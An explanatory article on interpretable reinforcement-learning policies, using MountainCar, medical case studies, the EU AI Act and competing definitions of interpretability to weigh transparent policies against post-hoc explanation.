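# Transparent policies for trustworthy AI: why they are proposed, and what makes a model of a decision-making agent interpretable

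## Policies, black boxes and two ways of making an agent understandable

A transparent policy is a decision rule for an artificial agent that a person can read, such as a short formula, a small decision tree or a few lines of code. The agent might be a robot, a program that plays a video game or a system that recommends medical treatment. Such agents often learn their rules by trial and error, and the learned rule is usually a neural network, a chain of arithmetic with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers that is too long for anyone to follow. Some researchers want to replace the network with a rule that people can read, while others keep the network and build separate tools to explain it. Both groups use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and one small example introduces most of these terms.

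### A car in a valley

MountainCar is a test problem that goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation of a standard software version, gives the physics in two lines. For position p, velocity v and action a, the next velocity and position are:

v′ = v + 0.001 × (a − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3p)

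p′ = p + v′

The action a is 0 for a push to the left, 1 for no push and 2 for a push to the right. The engine can change the velocity by at most 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025, so driving straight up fails. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a strategy that works, in which the car accelerates up one side until gravity stops it, then turns and accelerates up the other side, and repeats this until it has enough momentum to reach the flag.

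At each step the agent receives two numbers, the position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). That pair is the **state**. The three possible pushes are the **actions**. After every action the agent also receives a **reward**, a single number that scores the step, and in MountainCar the reward is −1 for each step. One attempt, or episode, begins with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. It ends when the car reaches position 0.5, or after 200 steps if it never does. The **return** is the total reward over the episode, so a car that needs 103 steps earns a return of −103. Many learning methods discount later rewards and work with

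G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less the distant future counts.

A **Markov decision process** consists of states, actions, a rule for how the state changes and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include velocity. Two cars at position −0.5, one rolling right and the other rolling left, will be in different places one step later and may well need opposite pushes.

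A **policy** is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A separate learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the return. The algorithm usually starts without knowing the equations above, and in MountainCar the reward is little help at first, since every step gives the same reward of −1 until an attempt happens to reach the flag. People want to read the policy that remains when training stops.

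### A policy made of nine numbers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for this car. It computes one score for each action:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Because each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the policy is linear. Anyone with a pocket calculator can work out what the car will do:

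| Position | Velocity | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | push right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | push right |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | no push |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.22 | 0.07 | push left |

The top two rows show the main idea, which is to push the car in the direction it is already moving. This is how a swing gains height, and it matches the strategy people describe in words.

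The other rows show that the slogan is only approximately right. The policy switches between left and right where their scores are equal, which is on the line v = 0.044p + 0.013 (rounded) rather than at v = 0. The line crosses zero velocity at a position of about −0.30. A car drifting slowly left gets a push to the right if it is left of that point, and a car climbing too slowly to the right of it gets a push back down. The policy also coasts when the car is moving fast to the right, from a speed of about 0.067 at position −0.5 and 0.032 at position 0.4. Coasting near the flag gains nothing, since the reward does not penalize fuel use.

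The last row looks like a mistake. Under Gymnasium's equations, a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 reaches the flag in 21 steps if it keeps pushing right. The policy pushes left instead, and the car rolls back into the valley. Perhaps a car that starts from the usual positions never reaches that state under this policy; the formula alone isn't enough to tell. But a reader can find the problem from the nine numbers and the two equations, without running the car.

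### The same job with 67,331 numbers

Stable-Baselines3's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0* is a neural network for the same task, from the collection of trained agents that Kohler and colleagues used as a source of experts. A DQN, or deep Q-network, outputs an estimate of the return that will follow each action. Like the linear policy, this one takes in two numbers and produces three scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Between the input and the output are two layers of 256 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In total, the network has 67,331 adjustable weights and constants.

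The network's average return is −103.40, so the car typically reaches the flag in a little over 100 steps. But computing a single action by hand takes 66,816 multiplications, compared with six for the linear policy. At ten seconds per multiplication, that is more than a week of nonstop work, and the reader would learn only which action the network takes in one state. The network's units also have no labels, such as "the car is moving right", to show what they represent.

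Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a **black box** if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. The MountainCar network is a black box only in the first sense, since anyone can download it and look at every weight. Models other than neural networks can also be black boxes. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) starts from a MountainCar controller that is a table with 151,941 entries, and treats it as a black box.

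Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. According to Rudin, a model of three rules about age and past crimes predicts this equally well, so the secret model may not need to be complicated. Even a tiny model can be hidden. Next to their printed formula, Kohler and colleagues show a program that loads a linear policy from a saved file and calls its prediction function. The program doesn't show the policy's arithmetic, but a reader could see it by opening the file. Disclosing the file would fully solve the problem here, but disclosure would not make the 67,331 numbers any easier to understand.

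### Reading the policy, or explaining it afterwards

The two broad responses to a black box are transparency and post-hoc explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) associates transparency with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?"

The transparent route means controlling the car with something like the nine-number formula. The reader then has the exact rule for every state, including states that no test run has visited. But the formula gives only the action, so the reader also needs the physics to know whether the car reaches its goal.

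The post-hoc approach keeps the network as the agent's policy and uses a separate method to explain it. The explanation depends heavily on the method.

One common kind of explanation measures how much each input mattered. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) measure this influence separately for the agent's behaviour, the outcomes it obtains and its predictions of those outcomes. They use the Shapley value, from game theory, which divides a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, position and velocity. The method starts with both hidden, reveals them one at a time, records how much each changes the probability of the action, and averages over the possible orders. While an input is hidden, the method usually averages the model's output over the values that input might have.

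The linear policy can stand in for the network here to make the sums easy to check. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the policy pushes the car right. Suppose a hidden velocity could be 0.02 or −0.02 and a hidden position −0.5 or −0.4, all equally likely. With both hidden, the probability of a push to the right is 0.5. Revealing the position leaves it at 0.5, and revealing the velocity raises it to 1. Velocity therefore gets a credit of 0.5 and position gets 0.

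If the hidden position is instead −0.5 or 0.2, only one of the four combinations leads to a push to the right, so the starting probability is 0.25. Revealing either input raises it to 0.5, and revealing both raises it to 1, so each input gets a credit of 0.375. The car, the policy and the action are unchanged, but the explanation changes from "velocity alone" to "both equally" because the comparison uses a different set of states. Both explanations are correct for their own comparisons, but neither contains the switching line, so a reader who has only the credits cannot work out what the car would do at another velocity.

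Another kind of post-hoc explanation consists of examples. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) produces a list of state-action pairs for a version of MountainCar with continuous actions. The list includes only remembered pairs that the agent relied on heavily, and a threshold controls its length. It might, for example, pair "near the bottom, rolling left" with "push left". Such a list is easy to inspect and gives a rough idea of the strategy, but the reader has to guess how the agent acts in states between those listed.

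Another way to explain a black-box network is to fit a simpler model, called a **surrogate**, to imitate it, and then examine the surrogate. The surrogate's **fidelity** is how often it gives the same output as the network on a specified set of states. Rudin points out that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about the network 10% of the time, and that even high fidelity does not show that the two models use the same inputs.

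The two routes are easiest to confuse here because the same formula could serve in either. For example, someone might train a nine-number formula to imitate the network. If the formula then drives the car, it is a transparent policy, and any difference from the network is a change in behaviour that the reader can see in the formula. If the network keeps driving and the formula only describes it, any difference is an error in the description.

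### Words that authors use differently

The literature does not distinguish these cases consistently. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists interpretability, explainability, intelligibility, comprehensibility, transparency and understandability, and reports that researchers have no consensus on the terms and sometimes use them interchangeably. The survey uses "interpretability" for a passive quality of a model and "explainability" for something done to a trained model from outside.

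In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and calls both approaches "explanations", while admitting that this is an abuse of language. The survey's category of interpretable policies includes 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. Rudin objects to calling approximations of a black box "explanations" and would prefer "summaries of predictions" for many of them.

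From here on, a **transparent policy**, or an "inherently interpretable" one, is a policy whose own computation, as deployed, is meant for a person to read. A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a trained model produced by a separate method. "Interpretable" on its own loosely describes anything a person can supposedly understand. It also has several stricter definitions, including simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time.

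A claim that an agent is interpretable depends on which computation selects its actions when it runs. *ReShap* (2026), for example, trains deep agents, applies SHAP (a popular method for estimating Shapley values) to their recorded behaviour, and builds new policies from the results. It calls these policies interpretable and compares their performance with that of the original agents. If a new policy replaces the deep agent in selecting actions, it may count as a transparent policy, provided that people can read it. If the deep agent still selects the actions, the new policy is a surrogate, and the key measure is its fidelity to the deep agent.

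## What inspecting an agent is meant to achieve

The usual argument for reading a policy is that it may not do everything its owner wants in every situation it could face. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the score developers use to train and test a model and the consequences of its mistakes in real use. For example, a hiring model should respect ethics and the law as well as pick productive workers, but its developers usually can't optimize ethics or legality directly.

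Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this gap "incompleteness" and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and include it in their calculations. If the designers of a clinical system make lower cholesterol its goal and forget that patients may stop taking the pills, the system's error estimates won't account for the omission.

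Doshi-Velez and Kim also name systems that need no explanation, including ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They need none either because a bad result has no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections.

### A pneumonia model that passed its tests

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. But another program, which learned readable rules from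 the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The rule described the data correctly. Doctors considered asthma combined with pneumonia so dangerous that they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. As Lipton points out, a hospital that used such a model for triage would treat asthma patients less aggressively, removing the reason for their low risk.

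In symbols, the models estimated

P(death | patient's record, usual care)

while the hospital needed

P(death | patient's record, sent home)

Test patients from the same hospitals had also received the usual care, so accuracy on them measured only how well a model estimated the first quantity, and even a perfect score would not have revealed the problem.

The team chose logistic regression over the neural network. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network had learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the data, one that adds up separate curves for single inputs and some pairs of inputs. It showed the asthma effect again, and also a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain.

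The researchers found the fault by reading a different model, without looking inside the network, and inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing. One rule and some medical knowledge were enough, so they didn't have to follow a whole computation.

### What a reward leaves out

Whereas the pneumonia model makes one prediction per patient, an agent takes a series of actions, and its learning algorithm searches for any behaviour that raises the return, including behaviour its designers never imagined. Suppose the owner of the car in MountainCar also wants to save fuel. The reward is −1 per step whatever the engine does, so two policies that both need 103 steps earn the same return, even if one coasts for 40 of them. A third policy that finished one step sooner by running the engine throughout would earn a higher return, and learning would favour it.

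The average return can also hide rare failures. The MountainCar network from the previous section averages −103.40. If a similar network missed the flag in one of 10,000 episodes and earned −200 in that episode, the failure would lower its average by only about 0.01.

The best-known medical example is the "AI Clinician", an agent for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski et al., 2018) uses hospital records to learn a policy for the doses. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorts the measurements at each step into one of 750 states. The 25 possible actions combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward comes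 only at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died, so it leaves out side effects and lasting disability. The agent never treated anyone, and learned entirely from what doctors had done and how their patients fared.

This policy is a table with 750 rows, short enough to print, but each row stands for a cluster of patients who are similar across 48 variables, and a reader can't easily tell which patients belong in it. Komorowski and colleagues used a second model to estimate which variables influenced the recommendations, and they judged the result clinically sensible. They reported that the policy had a higher estimated return than the doctors' treatment, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

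Gottesman and colleagues (2018) explain why evidence of both kinds can mislead, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. To estimate what a new policy would achieve from old records, researchers often give each patient a weight, multiplying one ratio for every step:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that doctors took it. Patients count heavily if their doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and hardly at all otherwise. If doctors and the policy agreed half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 262,144 would match over three days (18 steps). Komorowski and colleagues trained on about 17,000 admissions, so an estimate of this kind can rest on very few patients.

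The comparison of matched and unmatched doses has a different weakness. Very sick patients get large doses and often die. If a policy tends to recommend small doses, the patients whose treatment differs most from its advice will mostly be the sickest, and they would die more often even if the advice were worthless.

Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments the AI Clinician would have suggested for individual patients and disputed that it had learned an optimal strategy. Festor and colleagues (2022), who included members of the original team, defined four hazardous situations in sepsis care and compared the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions in recorded cases. The system made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage such choices and retrained the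 system.

A more readable policy would not have settled the dispute over mortality, since a short formula learned from the same records would suffer from the same confounding. Readers can recognize a dangerous recommendation only if they know what the right one would be. Doctors knew enough about asthma to check the rule, but they disagree about the best balance of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

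### Five purposes and what each demands of a reader

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* sorts the reasons for wanting intelligible agents into four groups. Ethical concerns are about whether an agent follows principles, such as fairness, that stakeholders have agreed on in advance. Legal concerns include safety, privacy and responsibility for accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. Operational concerns come from engineers, who want to debug an agent and make sure that it relies on meaningful relations rather than accidental ones. Usability concerns come from users, who may want to ask about a decision. The survey also suggests that transparent systems may be easier to train and may generalize better, but these learning benefits would not depend on anyone reading the policy.

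The worries that the four groups describe lead to at least five more specific tasks. A policy that is readable enough for one task may be useless for another.

To find a fault in a policy, a reader has to work out which situations some part of it applies to and notice that this part conflicts with something they know. The inputs must mean something to the reader, because otherwise they can't compare the policy with what they know. The reader can spend hours on this, and can find a fault after reading only a fragment, as in the asthma example. But finding no fault in a fragment shows little about the rest of the policy.

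Proving safety takes much more, because the conclusion has to hold for every state in some set. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that complex systems can almost never be tested completely, since nobody can list every scenario in which they may fail. The nine-number policy for MountainCar does allow a small proof. It prefers a push to the left over a push to the right only when the car's velocity v is less than 0.044p + 0.013, where p is its position. Since p never exceeds 0.6, that limit stays just below 0.04. The policy therefore never pushes left while the car is rolling right at 0.04 or faster, even in states that no test has visited. Proving that the car always reaches the flag is a job for a computer, because it means following the equations of motion through a hundred or more steps from every starting position.

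To assign responsibility after something has gone wrong, an investigator has to establish which state the agent received, which version of the policy was running and why the policy chose its action. This can show whether the cause was a bad rule, a broken sensor or a badly chosen reward that the policy optimized successfully. Blame also depends on who could have foreseen the failure and who had the power to prevent it. Good logs are essential to the investigation, and they let investigators learn something even from a black box by rerunning it with the corrected sensor reading.

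According to Lipton, an explanation helps a person contest a decision only if it gives clear reasoning based on claims that could turn out false, and offers some way to change the decision if they do. Given such an explanation, a borrower who was refused a loan might show that the bank has the wrong figure for their savings.

Many explanations consist of advice about what would have changed the outcome. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have been enough. The advice stays valid for larger savings, but it may fail if the applicant also opens a checking account. Changing jobs could also alter the decision, but changing housing would not. An applicant who receives only the advice can't know this. The paper proves that such advice is uninformative, in a technical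 sense, if it fails under small changes both to the suggested target and to the applicant's present situation. The model in the example is a decision tree, which the bank could read directly, but this doesn't help the applicant until the bank passes on the relevant part.

Disclosing how a model works can also make it easier to manipulate. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits, even though this doesn't make them better able to repay.

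Finally, someone who supervises an agent may have to decide within seconds whether to override it. An overall error rate doesn't help much with this because, as Lipton argues, it matters which cases a model gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, handing over control should not make results worse on average, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, supervision is worth keeping. The supervisor needs to recognize those cases as they come up, and may be able to do so without reading the policy. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has a rare heart condition, and that the agent receives no information about it, already has a reason to be cautious.

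### Trusted and trustworthy

People often give trust as the reason for transparency, but they mean different things by it. An agent is trusted if people are willing to rely on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance for the task at hand. Lipton argues that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But confidence can be partial. A police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to correct for racial bias in the records or for the effect of the extra patrols its forecasts lead to.

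According to *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, explainable systems are expected to be more trustworthy, but trust also depends on matters such as people's goals and their aversion to risk. A readable policy may well increase trust without improving the agent. The MountainCar formula looks sensible, yet in at least one state it pushes the car away from a flag within reach. A user who stops watching the car because a glance at the formula was reassuring is worse off than one who never saw the formula and kept watching.

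A good explanation makes people rely on the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong. If reliance rises in both cases, the explanation has only produced trust. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the European Union's AI Act, an unusual legal response to the problem because it mentions automation bias by name.

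### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this class through Annex III, which lists uses such as credit scoring, or through Annex I, which lists product laws such as those on medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Three articles deal with understanding such systems:

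| Article | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

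Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply in August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, does not postpone Article 86, so read literally, Article 86 already gives people that right. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

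None of the three articles, as presented on the European Commission's pages, requires a transparent model. *Article 13* specifies no type of model and requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Under *Article 14*, human overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". That phrase allows for post-hoc explanation. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer might be able to provide these without revealing how the model works.

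*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* similarly argued that the proposed version of the law neither required explanation techniques nor banned black boxes. The best textual argument for a stricter reading is *Recital 72*, according to which high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work. However, recitals guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding by themselves.

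Post-hoc methods may not be good enough to satisfy even the looser reading. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten of them from 1 to 5. Five received the lowest score for stability, which means that similar cases can get quite different explanations. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment of the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, though Article 86 itself doesn't spell this out.

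The right in Article 86 does not extend to critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a controller for a power grid. A sepsis adviser sold as a medical device would probably come under Annex I. Doctors using it would then benefit from Articles 13 and 14 from August 2028, but its patients would have no right under Article 86. A pneumonia model that sorts emergency patients might fall under Annex III, where that right does apply. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but separate laws are supposed to incorporate corresponding requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes many robots, into the same group.

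### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for transparency is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London argues that medicine already depends on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. London thinks that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than being able to explain its results.

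Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they can often get that in another way. For example, an auditor can check whether a lending system discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups, without knowing how it reaches them. Krishnan thinks people overlook such solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem to be solved.

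The asthma case is the obvious objection, since the neural network was accurate on test patients and would still have been dangerous in use. London could answer that accuracy on test patients was the wrong measure, and that a clinical trial of the whole triage system would have revealed the danger. That seems right, but the trial would have revealed it by sending asthma patients home, whereas the readable rule revealed it before anyone was hurt. Krishnan's alternative has a related limit, because the auditor has to know which groups to compare, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody thinks of some biases beforehand.

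Yet the asthma case also supports London to some extent. The rule looked wrong because doctors had a correct belief about asthma. If they had been mistaken, they might have "corrected" a sound rule. In sepsis, where there is less agreement about treatment, doctors would learn more from a randomized trial than from reading 750 rows, however long they spent on it. The objection is also convincing for postal sorting and collision avoidance, where the goal is clear and long use has shown how well the systems work.

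Reading an agent's policy is more useful when adequate tests are dangerous or too slow. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes. That many are easy to run in a simulated valley, but a clinical trial of that size would be very large. Reliability figures are also little use to someone contesting a decision. If 95% of a lender's refusals are correct, 50 of every 1,000 refused applicants should have got the loan, but none of them can use that figure to show that they were wrongly refused.

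## Choosing a definition of an interpretable policy

Some researchers call a policy interpretable if it is short, others if its parts make sense or if a particular expert can follow it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the biggest challenge in the field. The lack of an agreed definition is also a practical problem for anyone who has to approve an agent, because a policy can meet one definition and fail another.

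Four policies for the car in MountainCar help show where the definitions differ. Each policy receives the car's position and velocity and chooses whether to push left, push right or coast.

- The linear rule is the nine-number formula from the first section.
- The five-node tree has two tests and three leaves, which are the end points that name an action. It pushes left if the velocity is below 0. Otherwise it pushes right if the velocity is below 0.06, and coasts if not.
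- The thousand-leaf tree has 999 tests of this kind, on position as well as velocity.
- The tiny network has 15 adjustable numbers, with two hidden units between the inputs and the three scores.

The thousand-leaf tree is plausible because, as Kohler and colleagues point out, trees have to grow deep to imitate neural networks. Ringer and Tokic (2026) likewise find in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that the decision-tree rules people extract from trained policies often remain too complex to understand.

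### Short enough to work through

The strictest notion in Lipton is **simulatability**, which means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. For this, they should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the number of steps needed for a single output.

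A tree can be interpretable under one subtype but not the other. The thousand-leaf tree would fill about 40 pages if printed with one node per line, and nobody could keep it in mind. But if the tree is balanced, it reaches any action in at most ten comparisons, while the linear rule needs six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. So the tree is easier to work through for one action, but far harder to read as a whole. Kohler and colleagues, who apply both subtypes to policies, criticize papers that measure interpretability by the number of nodes in a tree, because a single decision visits only some of the nodes.

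Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human cognition is too limited for its meaning to vary by more than several orders of magnitude. It also follows that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Our network, with its 15 numbers, is quicker to read in full than the thousand-leaf tree.

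**Decomposability** means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The five-node tree easily meets this criterion because both of its tests are plain statements about the car's speed.

The individual weights in the linear rule are hard to interpret because only the differences between its three scores decide the action. Adding 10p to all three scores, where p is the car's position, changes every weight on position, yet the car behaves exactly as before. The weight of −0.763 could therefore have been 9.237, so it can't be explained on its own. The differences between scores can be interpreted, and one of them gives the line on which the policy switches between left and right. Lipton gives a related warning about weights in general.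 In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

The hidden units make the tiny network hard to interpret. One of them might compute 2p + 40v − 1 and output zero whenever the total is negative. The line where it switches on is easy to draw, but it need not match any concept that a driver or a physicist has a name for.

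**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the learning method rather than the finished model. For linear models, people can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. The linear rule is only partly transparent in this sense, because Kohler and colleagues used a standard regression to fit it to the actions of a deep network, whose own training is not transparent. This hardly matters to someone who reads the rule's nine numbers and then freezes them. It matters more if a system retrains itself every night and no one checks the new numbers.

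### Readers and domains

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This is much broader than anything in Lipton's account of transparency, because it includes explanations that come from outside the model.

This definition is broad enough that it arguably includes the 67,331-number network from the first section. MountainCar has only two inputs, so a computer can draw any policy for it, including that network, as a map that a child could read, with position along one axis, velocity along the other, and a colour for each action. Nobody can draw such a map for the sepsis policy, which sorts patients by 48 variables.

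Doshi-Velez and Kim expect what counts as interpretable to vary with the task and the reader. A doctor making a decision at the bedside has little time, while a scientist may spend hours on a model. They call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and suggest looking at what these are, how many there are, whether they form a hierarchy and how they interact. Experts have larger chunks because they already group things together, and they may prefer a somewhat bigger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

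Rudin argues that no all-purpose definition is possible because interpretability depends on the domain. An interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain's structure. One such constraint is monotonicity, which means that raising an input can only move the output in one direction.

The linear rule happens to have a similar property. At any fixed position, as the velocity rises from strongly leftward to strongly rightward, the action goes from pushing left to pushing right to coasting, sometimes skipping a stage but never going back. This is because the weights on velocity in the three scores are −30.830, 8.237 and 22.592, and a higher velocity always raises a score with a larger weight relative to one with a smaller weight. The five-node tree has the same order. The thousand-leaf tree and the tiny network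 may not, unless their designers impose it.

Rudin considers sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for data with meaningful columns, since people can hold at most 7 ± 2 things in mind at once. The figure comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Rudin also cites Nelson Cowan's 2010 paper on "the magical mystery four", which puts the limit lower. If each number counts as one thing, the linear rule's nine numbers are at Miller's upper limit and the network's 15 exceed it. But it isn't obvious that people hold each number in mind as a separate thing. Someone who remembers the linear rule as "push the way you are rolling, with a small correction for position" holds at most two items, though they lose some detail.

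Sparsity doesn't work for images, where using only a few pixels would make no sense. Rudin's example of an interpretable image model is a neural network that compares parts of a bird photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs, and adds up the similarities to name the species. No one could work through it by hand, so it fails Lipton's first test, but it passes Rudin's because the model actually computes these comparisons and they resemble the way people explain such judgments to each other.

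Rudin also describes models that are long as a whole but give short reasons for individual decisions. A lender might refuse a loan if any one of hundreds of conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of bad accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that held. This works because the lender doesn't have to justify approvals, which would mean showing that every condition is false. With agents, the absence of an action often needs explaining too. One condition may explain why a car braked, but after a crash investigators want to know why it did not brake, which would mean showing that every condition for braking was false.

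### How hard the questions are

In computer science, interpretability can be defined without reference to people. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares families of models by how much computation it takes to answer specific questions about their decisions.

A small rule illustrates the questions. Let a be 1 if the car is rolling right, b be 1 if it is left of the valley floor, and c be 1 if it has nearly stopped, and let each be 0 otherwise. The rule pushes the car right if 2a + b + c is at least 2. If the car is rolling right at a good speed on the left-hand slope, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the sum is 3 and the rule pushes the car right.

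- What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? One input is enough: if the car were rolling left, the sum would be 1.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? "Rolling right" is sufficient, since the sum is then at least 2 whatever else is true.
- Does a proposed reason guarantee it? "Left of the valley floor" does not, because the sum could be 1.
- If only some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases give this decision? Among cars left of the valley floor, it is three out of four.

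All of this takes a minute with three inputs, but the theory describes how the work grows when there are hundreds. "Fast" in the table means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method always avoids explosive growth in the work, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
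| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Checking a proposed reason | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Counting cases | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Comparisons like these lead to a formal definition in which one family of models is strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first family and is hard for a strictly higher class for the second. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all four questions, and linear models are more interpretable than networks on three. On the fourth, counting, linear models and networks are in the same class, although there are fast and accurate approximations for linear models and, under standard assumptions, none for networks.

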